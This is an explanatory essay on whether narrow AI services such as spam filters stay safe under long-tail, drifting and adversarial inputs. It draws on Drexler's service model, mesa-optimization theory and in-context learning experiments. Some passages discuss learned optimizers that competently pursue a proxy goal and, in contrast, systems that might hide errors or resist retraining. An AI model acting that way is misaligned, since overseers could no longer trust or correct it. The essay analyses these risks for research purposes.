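# Long-Tail, Open-Ended and Adversarial Inputs and the Safety of Narrow AI Services

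## What is a narrow AI service, and why would steady inputs keep it safe?

An AI service is an AI system that does one bounded task with bounded resources, such as filtering mail or driving a taxi in one city. Most writing about the dangers of advanced AI has concerned a single general agent that can take on almost any task and pursues its own goals over long periods. One proposal for safe advanced AI is to build many services instead of such an agent.

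The fullest statement of that proposal is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler defined services as tasks performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. His standard example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, puts out a text and is finished. It might draw on deep knowledge of history or engineering to translate well, but good optimization would apply that knowledge only to translating. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of the report, wrote that a superintelligent Google Translate would still be a translation app, even though it would handle multilingual puns with ease.

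Drexler argued that a collection of narrow AI services could have general ability, even though some task will always lack a tool, because developing a new service is itself a service. Some systems would interpret what a client wants, others would propose designs, and others would build, test and upgrade the result. When a new task arose, these development services would produce a new system for it, so no single system would need general ability. Drexler called the whole collection comprehensive AI services.

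The proposal relies on a difference between how people and software learn. People learn as they act and cannot switch the learning off. Drexler pointed out that a software system can perform tasks without learning from them, while a separate development process pools the experience of many copies and sends out an improved version. When he called such products "stable", he meant that the software does not rewrite itself, whether or not its inputs are steady.

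### How a mail filter works, and how it fails

Developers of a mail filter start with past messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. A training process, usually gradient descent, adjusts the model's numerical weights in small steps so that its answers match the labels more often. The developers then deploy the model on new mail and keep its weights fixed. A model like this, which assigns inputs to set categories and stays the same between retrainings, is called a fixed classifier. To update it, a separate retraining pipeline collects and labels new messages, then trains, tests and releases a new version.

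Google's *Thresholds and the Confusion Matrix* (2025), a page of its machine-learning course, uses a spam filter to explain two kinds of error. The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability of being spam, and the operator picks a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, messages scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the message scoring 0.99 does. A legitimate message in the spam folder is a false positive, and spam in the inbox is a false negative. Raising the threshold usually gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, so the operator has to decide which mistake is worse.

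The filter's input distribution is how often each kind of message arrives. It is stable if those frequencies stay the same. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a system is trained on and the inputs it receives in use. A small shift does little harm to most current systems, as long as the two sets of inputs are alike in the ways that matter for the task.

Training may leave a set of stored heuristics, also called cached heuristics, in the model's weights. These are rules that the model applies unchanged to every input. A filter might in effect contain the rule that a request for a password from an unknown sender raises the score, though real learned rules are seldom so easy to read from the weights. The alternative is run-time adaptation, in which the model works out a response to the particular case as it runs. A system would be adapting at run time if it followed the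 link in a message, compared the wording with the sender's earlier mail and reasoned about what the sender wanted. It would also be adapting if a user showed it five misfiled messages and it then filed a sixth correctly, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The form of run-time adaptation that matters most for safety is optimization by the trained model itself. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on the training task. They call it the base optimizer. The trained model may sometimes fit the definition too, which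 makes it a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Its objective comes from training and need not be the one its developers intended.

A system can be optimized without being an optimizer itself. Hubinger and colleagues borrow the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, though the cap itself does no searching. A mail filter can likewise be very good at catching spam without representing that as an aim. A model's behaviour alone doesn't establish whether it is an optimizer, because the definition concerns its internal algorithm.

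### From steady inputs to harmless failures

Put together, these ideas give an argument for the safety of narrow services:

1. The task is narrow and its input distribution stable, so the cases in use resemble the cases in training.
2. Training can therefore find good responses in advance and store them as heuristics. Search or learning at run time would add cost and little accuracy.
3. Developers who select for accuracy and low cost will tend to get models without that extra machinery.
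4. A model made of stored heuristics does not compare possible actions against an objective, so it has no goal of its own to pursue.
5. Its failures are then errors, wrong outputs for particular inputs. They are not moves in a plan.

There is decent support for the claim that training on a narrow task need not produce a model that searches. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. They also expected many models of their time not to search, because when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, it is generally more efficient to do the optimization during training and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics. Drexler used vehicles to illustrate how specialized designs give up abilities their jobs don't require, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus can't hold the land speed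 record. Developers can also set the penalty on computation above its market price, solely to discourage planning that the task doesn't need.

All of this is a claim about tendencies. Nothing in it proves that a given service contains no search.

An example of a model with a goal shows how a plan differs from an error. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes, where every door happens to be red. Training might produce an agent that aims for doors or one that aims for red things, and the two would behave alike until someone put them in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. There the second agent would navigate competently to the wrong place. A mail filter made of stored heuristics just misfiles some of the mail that is unlike anything in its training data. Someone could lose their savings to a phishing message as a result, but the filter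 does not steer towards that loss, and it has no goal that would be served by hiding the mistake or resisting the retraining that would fix it.

Drexler argued that a system optimized for a bounded task, especially one that ends after a fixed time, need not have the open-ended goals that would make self-preservation or gathering resources useful to it. On this view, a service may search through thousands of aircraft designs and still be safe, because its search is limited to the task. The argument from stored heuristics is more ambitious because it depends on the service not searching at all, which also makes it easier to undermine. Hubinger and colleagues connect that argument with services. They suggest that building many restricted services might make learned optimizers less likely, because they think varied and novel environments favour models that search.

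In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with Drexler that a trained model can run without learning anything further, but wrote that the systems people worry about are those that do learn or plan in use. Drexler had acknowledged in the report that a single system can both learn and act, though it need not, and mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot that was still learning while in use. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, he grants that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and claims only that selection for task performance does not by default produce a drive to survive. He expects "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and does not start projects of its own.

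### Four ways for inputs to be troublesome

The whole numbered argument depends on its first premise, that the cases in use resemble the cases in training. This premise can fail, or appear to fail, in four ways that call for different responses.

A long tail consists of many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose a mail filter receives 10,000 unusual kinds of message, each making up one in a million of all its mail. Together they are 1% of the mail. A training set of a million messages will contain, on average, one example of each kind, but by chance it will contain no examples of about 37% of them. The filter will keep receiving unfamiliar mail for years because the training set was too small, even though the input distribution is stable. With five million messages, the training set would miss less than 1% of the kinds.

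A long tail does not by itself make a distribution unstable, and it need not require adaptation at run time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out how best to learn from a fixed distribution of many subpopulations, some of them very rare. He counts a label as memorized if the model gives it correctly when the example is in the training data and probably would not otherwise. When a kind of case appears just once in a training set of *n* examples, the learner cannot tell whether its true frequency is about 1/*n*, in which case memorizing it will improve accuracy, or far lower, in which case memorizing it will barely help. The learner therefore does best to memorize both. In his numerical example, with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of case whose frequencies fall off as word counts typically do, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind,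 and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest attainable. The remedy for a long tail is therefore more storage and more data. But Feldman's result is about average accuracy, so it gives little assurance of safety where an error on a single rare case can kill someone.

Concept drift is change over time in the inputs or in the right answers to them, whatever the cause. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it formally as a difference between two times in the joint distribution *p<sub>t</sub>*(*X*, *y*), the probability at time *t* of meeting input *X* together with correct answer *y*. In virtual drift the inputs change, as when a spam filter receives a rush of mail from accountants in tax season. In real drift the correct answer for a given input changes, as when a reader who welcomed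 a shop's newsletter last year now considers it spam. Oda (2026) argues in *What Changed?* that only real drift calls for retraining. For virtual drift, the paper recommends reweighting the existing data or collecting more, since retraining wastes labels and can make the model's probabilities less accurate.

Drift and the long tail can look alike from inside a service, because both present the model with unfamiliar cases. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of virtual drift. In the first, inputs move towards a previously sparse region, so cases that were once in the tail become common. In the second, they spread into a region that was previously empty. Stored rules may well cope with the first kind if the training set was large enough, but the training set had no examples of the second kind from which to form rules.

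An adaptive adversary is an opponent who changes the inputs in response to the model in use. The result is still concept drift by the formal definition, which covers changes in the distributions whatever their cause. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of credit-card fraud, where customers spend differently in the holiday season and fraudsters switch tactics. It classes the first change as real drift and the second as virtual. The labels could easily be reversed, since a fraudster who copies ordinary purchases changes the chance that an ordinary-looking purchase is fraudulent. They also don't capture the difference that matters for safety, which is that the fraudsters' change depends on what the bank's model lets through, while holiday shopping would happen whichever model the bank used.

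That dependence means a blind spot can do much more damage. If a mail filter misjudges a kind of message that makes up one in a million of its natural traffic, the blind spot affects only one message in a million. But a spammer who discovers it can exploit it with as many messages as they can send. Good accuracy on last month's mail is then only weak evidence of good accuracy on next month's.

The remaining problem is an open-ended supply of new tasks. Users might want the filter to summarize a thread or check whether an attached invoice is forged. More spam labels wouldn't establish what a good answer is, because these are different tasks. Drexler would hand such requests to the development services, which would build something for them and leave the filter as narrow as before. A model that can only output a spam score stays narrow more or less automatically. This is harder to guarantee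 for a language model that can accept and produce any text, because the limits of its task depend on what its operators permit.

Rare events, changing conditions and inventive opponents can keep presenting a narrow service with new cases. The question is whether the service can still rely on stored heuristics, or whether it must search, plan or learn as it runs and so lose part of what made it safe.

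## Why might varied and novel inputs favour models that search?

The main argument that varied and novel inputs favour models that search comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They argued from theory because they expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also doubted that an experimenter could tell whether a given network was an optimizer, since nobody had a precise general definition of one and researchers could read little of what went on inside networks. They therefore gave reasons to expect search more in some conditions than in others, but did not measure how often it arises.

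### Two places to do the work

To do a task well, a system has to rule out bad responses. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work, which they call optimization power, in bits. Each bit halves the remaining candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one. Either the base optimizer does the work in advance, by giving the model stored heuristics, or the trained model does it for each case at run time.

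Go, chess and shogi were already difficult to handle entirely in advance. The best programs for these games used learned heuristics to pick out promising moves and judge positions, combined with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network without this search would have to learn something like it to play chess well, at least with a realistic amount of computing power.

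They attribute this to the diverse, branching nature of the games. A stored heuristic has to work in every position it covers, while a search only has to find a good move in the current one. Search also adjusts to a new case immediately, whereas the base optimizer can change the model's response only by altering the weights. For example, a mail filter made of stored rules will keep misjudging a new kind of scam until the next version comes out, while a filter that could try several explanations of the message might catch the scam the day it arrives.

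### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a simple formula. Suppose a system will meet *N* types of case, and each type needs a completely different policy, meaning a rule for choosing responses. The base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization power to spend. It can spend some of them on giving the model an ability to search, and *f*(*x*) is the cost in training of a model that can apply *x* bits of search at run time. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning stored policies, and training has to divide them among all *N* types. Run-time search needs no such division, because the model can apply all *x* bits to whichever case it has in front of it. Each case therefore gets a total of

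(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total as large as possible without spending more than *P*.

One more bit of search adds one bit to every case. Acquiring it takes *f*′(*x*) bits of training, which would otherwise have added *f*′(*x*)/*N* bits to each case. If each further bit of search takes more training than the last, adding search is worthwhile until *f*′(*x*) = *N*. More varied inputs raise *N*, and so justify using more training for an extra bit of search.

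Hubinger and colleagues leave *f* unspecified. For illustration, let *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000. Then *f*′(*x*) = 2*x*, so the best choice is *x* = *N*/2, up to a limit of 100 bits, where search uses the whole training budget.

| Types of case (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*) | Bits per case from stored policies | Total bits per case | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
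| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With two types of case, search adds only half a bit to a total of 5,000 bits per case. With 20 types, it adds 1%. With 200 types, it doubles the total, and the best model has no tuned policies. Beyond that point, the model can't acquire any more search, but stored policies would provide even less per case, only 5 bits with 2,000 types.

The choice of *f* is arbitrary, and the numbers depend on it. For example, if *f* included a fixed 2,500 bits for any search at all, the best model would do no search unless *N* exceeded 100, at which point the optimum would jump from zero to about 50 bits. A fixed addition like this is plausible because gradient descent works by small improvements, and a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves anything. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability.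 Training might not find a learned optimizer even if it were the best model available.

They compare the trade-off to biological evolution, though they call the analogy loose. Evolution's tuning is spread over a huge range of situations, so the policies it built directly into plants are simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out some of their responses on the spot, and humans can do so in environments their ancestors never met.

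### Pressures from simplicity, people and time

A bias towards simplicity could also favour search. Training tends to produce simpler models, partly because developers penalize complexity and partly because neural networks tend to learn simple functions. A search procedure can be a very short description of a complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model whose task is to output a path through one long maze. A general method for finding paths through mazes takes up much less space than a list of every turn. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a model that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

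This counts against the argument that steady inputs make a service safer, because the maze never changes. The effect does depend on strong pressure for brevity, though, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how much of it realistic training methods supply. Evolution had to specify the brain through DNA, which put it under much more pressure to compress than gradient descent, which sets each weight directly. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search, but has less need of a compact policy. Compression also requires some regularity in the task, so a classifier that has to learn random labels gains nothing from a general method.

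Tasks that involve people can also favour models that search. People often choose actions by working out what will achieve their aims, so a model that predicts them may have to represent this reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model could then reuse it to choose its own outputs. They think this might happen even when the task isn't about people, if people produced the training data.

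The suggestion matters for services with human opponents. A mail filter can recognize the wording of last month's spam without representing the spammer. To anticipate how the spammer will reword a message to get past it, the filter needs something closer to the spammer's own planning. That still wouldn't make the filter an optimizer, since it could simulate the spammer's choices and use the result only to adjust a score. Hubinger and colleagues suggest how a model that represents planners might come to plan itself, but they give no evidence of how often training produces this result.

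Limits on computing time, by contrast, favour models that search less. If developers penalize slow models, the base optimizer tends to build useful heuristics into the model during training, which leaves less for the model to compute when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect penalties on running time to discourage learned optimizers, though they expect penalties on description length to favour them. Memory weakens the effect of a time limit, because a model that can save intermediate results can spread a long computation over many steps.

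The toy model accounts for acquiring the ability to search in training, but leaves out most of the computation needed to run each search, apart from a note that limited computing power must cap *x* somewhere. The crudest kind of search tries candidates at random and keeps the best, so every extra bit doubles the number of candidates needed. Ten bits take about a thousand candidates and 20 bits take about a million. Better algorithms need far fewer, but a service that handles huge numbers of cases still has little time for each. If the time limit capped search at 10 bits, the total with 200 types of case would be 59.5 bits, not much better than the 50 available from stored policies alone.

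Later in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a learned optimizer does arise, a time penalty may favour one that pursues an easily computed stand-in for the intended objective. They add that working out such stand-ins in advance is useful only while they stay reliably connected to the objective. Similarly, a mail filter's stored rule that treats a certain phrase as a sign of spam is useful only until spammers drop the phrase.

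### Restricting the task

Hubinger and colleagues thought that restricted services might discourage search and still compete with general systems. In the toy model, restriction works by reducing *N*, but a narrow task can still have a large *N*. A mail filter does one job but may have to handle thousands of kinds of message, while a program that plays a hundred simple games might need only a hundred short policies. Splitting a general agent into services helps to the extent that each service has fewer kinds of case to handle differently.

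Their other suggestion was to have programmers write the search algorithm explicitly, as they did for chess, so that the network learns only how to evaluate the options. A search hidden inside the network would then improve performance less, so training would favour it less. Developers can see what the program is searching through and can train the evaluation directly, though the evaluation may still be wrong about cases unlike those in the training data. Safety then depends on controlling the search rather than avoiding it.

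### How well do the assumptions hold?

The toy model assumes that no two types of case can share a policy. Real cases overlap a great deal, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that *N* depends on how finely we divide them. Suppose the 200 types fall into ten families, and one policy works for every type in a family. The effective *N* is then 10, the best amount of search falls from 100 bits to 5, and search raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5.

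However, overlap between inputs doesn't always help stored heuristics. Chess positions have plenty in common, but they mostly share the method of finding a good move, and often not the move itself. Search does best in such cases. A new spam message, by contrast, may be an old trick in new words, in which case the old answer still applies. The number of unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether a service needs search. The number that need an answer the service couldn't have stored matters more.

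The formula also gives every type of case the same weight, because it is designed to raise the minimum level of performance. Ordinary training minimizes average error, which gives the same formula only if all types are equally common. If ten common types each make up 9.9% of inputs and 190 rare types share the other 1%, maximizing the average number of bits means spending all tuning on the common types. The best amount of search is then about 5 bits, which is all the rare types get. In practice, tuning the common cases would have diminishing returns and some effort would go to rare ones, but a long tail can still leave a service bad at rare cases without making training much more likely to produce a searcher.

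Minimum performance matters more when an adversary adapts, because spammers send whatever the filter handles worst. The toy model fits a service under attack better than one facing a stable long tail, if developers train for the worst case and not just for average performance on past data.

Another assumption is that the amount of training needed to learn to search hardly depends on *N*. Hubinger and colleagues argue for this by saying that optimization is a general method that looks much the same in every environment. But efficient search usually exploits the structure of a particular problem. For instance, finding the longest path through a network is easy if the network has no loops and extremely hard in general. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) includes a theorem comparing a learned planner that can adjust how it searches with planners that use one fixed search configuration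 for every task. The learned planner can strictly outperform every fixed configuration if the tasks differ in the right ways and the planner is expressive enough.

The theorem doesn't compare search with stored heuristics or guarantee that training will find the better planner. It does suggest that a varied environment may require varied ways of searching, which would take more training to acquire. If the training required, *f*, were *N* × *x*²/20, it would still equal *x*² for 20 types of case but would be ten times as high for 200. The best amount of search would be 10 bits in both situations, and with 200 types the total would be 55 bits instead of 100. Search would still help, but greater variety would no longer favour more of it.

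Search also works only as well as a system can identify its options and predict their consequences. A chess program can list the legal moves and compute exactly what position each one leads to. Most services have much less information. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports an experiment in which a planner relied on a learned world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The experiment compared predicted with actual results at 720 states in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Optimizing the plans improved the predicted results, but the actual results stalled. The planner also completed different tasks depending on its random starting actions, and over many restarts it reached far more goals than in a typical single run.

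A learned world model is likely to be least accurate on novel inputs, which are the cases where search is supposed to have the advantage. A mail filter faces a more basic difficulty, because comparing its two possible outputs doesn't help unless it can tell which is right. It would have to search through explanations of the message, or gather more evidence by following a link. A self-driving taxi is better suited to search, because it can predict where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds and compare several paths.

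Finally, the toy model holds *P* fixed, although developers can keep training new versions after release. With 200 types of case and ten times the training budget, stored policies alone would provide 500 bits per case, and the best model with search would reach 550. Training would still produce 100 bits of search, but search would improve performance by a tenth instead of doubling it.

With these corrections, the argument for search is strongest when the same method works across cases with different answers, and the system can predict the consequences of its choices and has time to compare them. The argument is much weaker if the inputs are novel but don't meet these conditions.

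### Will competition favour systems that act?

There is also an economic argument that developers will abandon restricted systems, whatever training alone would do. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI might by default be a tool. A tool in his sense finds the highest-scoring option and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user.

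Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to systems that act for themselves, partly because waiting for people slows tools down. If human approval takes up half the time needed for each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the overall speed. Users also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would usually rather be at the destination already. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might delay the change, but thought the pressure towards it would remain.

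Gwern also expected that systems that act would become more intelligent than those that don't. A system that can choose which data to learn from, or how long to work on a hard input, will tend to outperform one that can't. Data from human experts lacks the situations that follow the worst mistakes, because experts avoid those mistakes. Gwern wrote that a tool trained on such data may be safe in the sense that it isn't an agent, yet still be very unsafe outside routine use. This is a serious objection to relying on stored heuristics for long-tail inputs.

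The economic part of Gwern's argument is less of a threat to narrow services, because a service can act without searching. A mail filter moves messages without asking anyone, and it can do this with stored rules alone. Google Maps searches through routes but leaves the action to a person. Competition can therefore remove the human from a service without putting a search inside the model. Many of Gwern's examples of useful choices, such as selecting data or designing the network, also belong to training, so the released model need not make them. His examples of systems that vary their computation from one input to the next are harder to answer in this way, because they concern the deployed model.

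Drexler answered the competitive argument by pointing out that people value AI systems for the services they deliver, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that none of these requires a general agent with aims of its own. He accepted that speed will favour AI control of tactical decisions, including steering vehicles, launching defensive missiles and trading in financial markets. For long-term strategy, he thought quality mattered more than speed, and that a system that can make excellent decisions could also offer a human excellent options. This argument supports the claim that humans can keep control of strategy better than it supports the claim that services will stay simple. Driving and blocking fraud are tactical tasks under his distinction, and he admitted that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

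In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) gave a different reason to think that a system can be intelligent without being an agent. Most of the computation behind a GPT model goes into training it to continue a piece of text. Barak compared the resulting model to a forklift, which adds to the strength of whoever drives it and has no destination of its own. He didn't claim that such a model was safe, since the driver could be a person or an AI agent. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about human modelling, a network that learns to predict human writing is also among the more likely to develop planning machinery.

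In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an online discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's proposal, one participant credited him with roughly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate. The participant's reason was that developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could because there was so much money in it. This is some evidence about general-purpose language models, but much weaker evidence about a mail filter, which already acts without supervision and has little time to search.

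## When does training on changing tasks produce a model that learns as it runs?

Hubinger and colleagues doubted that an experiment could show whether a network was an optimizer. Testing whether a network learns as it runs is much easier. An experimenter trains the network, freezes its weights, gives it an unfamiliar task and checks whether it improves with experience. Any improvement has to come from what the network retains about the task, since its weights can't change. Researchers call training that produces this ability meta-learning, or learning to learn.

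### Learning to play a slot machine

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) presented nearly the same method in the same month. Both used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase the reward it collects. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they carried a list of numbers from each step to the next as memory. At each step, the network received its previous action and the reward that followed. It trained on thousands of tasks drawn at random from one family. Its memory lasted for a whole task and was cleared before the next.

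Under these conditions a network does well only if it identifies its current task. The name RL² refers to two processes. Slow reinforcement learning shapes the weights, which then carry out a fast kind of reinforcement learning in memory. Nobody programs the fast process. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even the pressure to explore is implicit, because a network that has to maximize its reward over several attempts at a task gains from identifying the task early.

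Wang and colleagues' simplest task was a slot machine with two arms. Each arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. For every new game, a computer picks the two probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and the player gets 100 pulls. A stored preference for one arm doesn't help, since always pulling the left arm earns 50 on average, the same as pulling at random. A player who knew the better arm from the start would average about 67.

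A game might begin like this. The estimates are those of an ideal statistician, who puts an arm's probability of paying out at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* payouts in *n* pulls.

| Pull | Arm | Payout | Estimate for left arm | Estimate for right arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
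| 4 | Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

After the second pull the estimates are equal, but the right arm is the better choice because the player knows nothing about it yet. After the fourth, the right arm has the higher estimate, though a good player would return to the left arm after a run of failures. In a trained network, the weights are the same in every row and only the memory changes. The memory has to hold something that serves the same purpose as the last two columns.

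After 20,000 training games, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new games. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this one. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show what the method can achieve rather than how it usually performs. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it played no better than chance.

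Duan and colleagues tried machines with more arms. With five arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 78.7 on average, compared with 78.3 for an approximation to the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins approximation, 438.9 compared with 463.7. When they trained a network of the same design to imitate the Gittins approximation, it performed equally well, so the shortfall came from the slow training process rather than a limit on what the network could represent.

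The learned procedure depends on the family of tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on two-armed machines whose payout probabilities always added up to one, the networks used this relationship and played about as well as the Gittins index. On machines with independent arms, they did worse than a network trained on such machines. In another experiment, the probabilities changed slowly in some games and quickly in others. The network gave more weight to recent payouts when the probabilities were changing quickly, and it beat learning rules with a fixed rate. A model with frozen weights can therefore keep up with concept drift, at least if its training included similar drift.

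Two further experiments produced behaviour that looks more like planning. In the first, one arm of an eleven-armed machine paid only 0.55 on average, but the amount revealed which of the other ten arms paid 5. The trained network pulled the informative arm first, although pulling one of the other ten at random would have earned 1.4 on average, and then collected 5 on each of its four remaining pulls. In the second, a two-stage choice task from neuroscience, the network's choices matched a pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning with an internal model of the environment. The algorithm that trained the network did no planning of this kind, but Wang and colleagues warned that other explanations fit the same pattern.

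### Learning from context when storage would do

The 2016 networks had to learn as they ran, because they could not win one game with what they had stored about the last. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which properties of the training data produced this ability. Transformers, the design behind most language models, can refer back to every earlier part of their input.

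The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence consisted of eight labelled drawings and a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by storing the labels in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could also find a matching drawing and copy its label. Such bursts are typical of natural data, where a rare name may be absent from most documents and then occur ten times in one.

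Two tests on the trained models distinguished these strategies. To measure in-context learning, the experimenters showed a model four drawings of each of two unfamiliar characters, with the characters randomly labelled 0 and 1, and then asked it to label another drawing of one of them. Guessing would be right half the time. To measure storage, they asked it to label a familiar character that was missing from the context.

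A higher proportion of bursty sequences produced more in-context learning and less storage. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored versions, had the same effect. Giving each character several possible labels, or using more varied drawings of it, also encouraged in-context learning. In-context learning required both bursty sequences and a large number of rare characters.

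Most models acquired one ability instead of the other. The exception was a model trained on a long-tailed distribution, in which a character's frequency was proportional to 1 divided by its rank, roughly as with words in natural languages. This model stored the labels of the ten most common characters and also learned from context. It did not store the labels of rare characters, and its answers about them were no better than chance when the context held no example.

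A model that learns as it runs handles the long tail differently from the good learner Feldman described, which memorizes rare cases. It can learn to handle a rare case as it runs only if its input contains some evidence about how to do so. For example, a filter that sees each message alone can't copy the label of an earlier scam.

Recurrent networks never learned from context in these experiments, even though Chan and colleagues matched them to the transformer in size and trained them on the same data. The 2016 networks were also recurrent, but they did learn as they ran. The results probably differ because a network's design matters most when learning as it runs helps on the training data but isn't necessary.

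### How many tasks does it take?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) looked for the number of training tasks at which a transformer stops recalling old tasks and starts solving new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The model saw up to 16 examples, each pairing an input *x* (another list of eight numbers) with the answer *y* = *w*·*x* plus random noise. It then had to predict the answer for the next input. Training used a fixed set of *M* tasks, with new inputs each time.

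A model does best on the training tasks by averaging all *M* of them, giving most weight to those that fit the examples. For new tasks, the best method is ridge regression, a standard method that fits *w* to the examples directly and pulls the result slightly towards zero.

An example where *w* is a single number shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose the known tasks are *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, the new task is *w* = 2, and every example is *x* = 1, *y* = 2. With the noise variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used, recall multiplies the weight of each known task by exp(−2(2 − *w*)²) for every example. Nearly all the weight goes to *w* = 1 because it fits better, so recall estimates *w* as about 1 however many examples there are. Ridge regression estimates *w* as 2*k*/(*k* + 0.25) after *k* examples, which is 1.60 after one, 1.88 after four and 1.97 after 16.

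Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the recall method, accurate on old tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks they came closer to ridge regression. To find the number of tasks at which the change becomes decisive, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training data without adding tasks. The extra data moved the model towards recall if the number of tasks was below a threshold, and towards ridge regression if it was above. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main model and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one. It rose roughly in proportion to the number of values in *w*, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number.

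This result complicates the argument that narrow training produces stored heuristics. Recall would have scored better on the training tasks at any finite *M*, but above the threshold training produced a method that solves tasks outside the set. Developers who reward only performance on known cases may therefore get a model that learns as it runs. Weight decay, a common technique that penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold. In the smaller model, adding or widening layers raised it, which fits the idea that learning is less necessary in a network with more room for storage.

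Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already found a similar change with images. They made each task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels in a different random way and shuffling the labels. When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorized them all and gained nothing from seeing examples. When trained on more, it used the examples to identify which known task it was facing. When trained on at least 8,192, it could learn new tasks.

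The resulting procedure also worked on pictures of a different kind. After training on scrambled digits and seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, the model classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time. A network trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent reached 51%. The model did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with an accuracy of only 19%.

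The model hardly improved for around 35,000 training steps, and then its errors fell sharply. This plateau lasted longer when there were more tasks, and some models trained with small batches were still on it when the experiment ended. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using one fixed arrangement of labels for part of each batch, which gave the model something easy to memorize first. The plateau resembles the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised for learned optimizers.

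Later work supports the main result and adds a qualification. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives the change mathematically in a simplified model. In this model, error on new tasks rises as training continues if there are few training tasks, and falls steadily if there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of learner. More varied training narrowed the gap between performance on old and new tasks for both, but it also made one of them less accurate on the old tasks.

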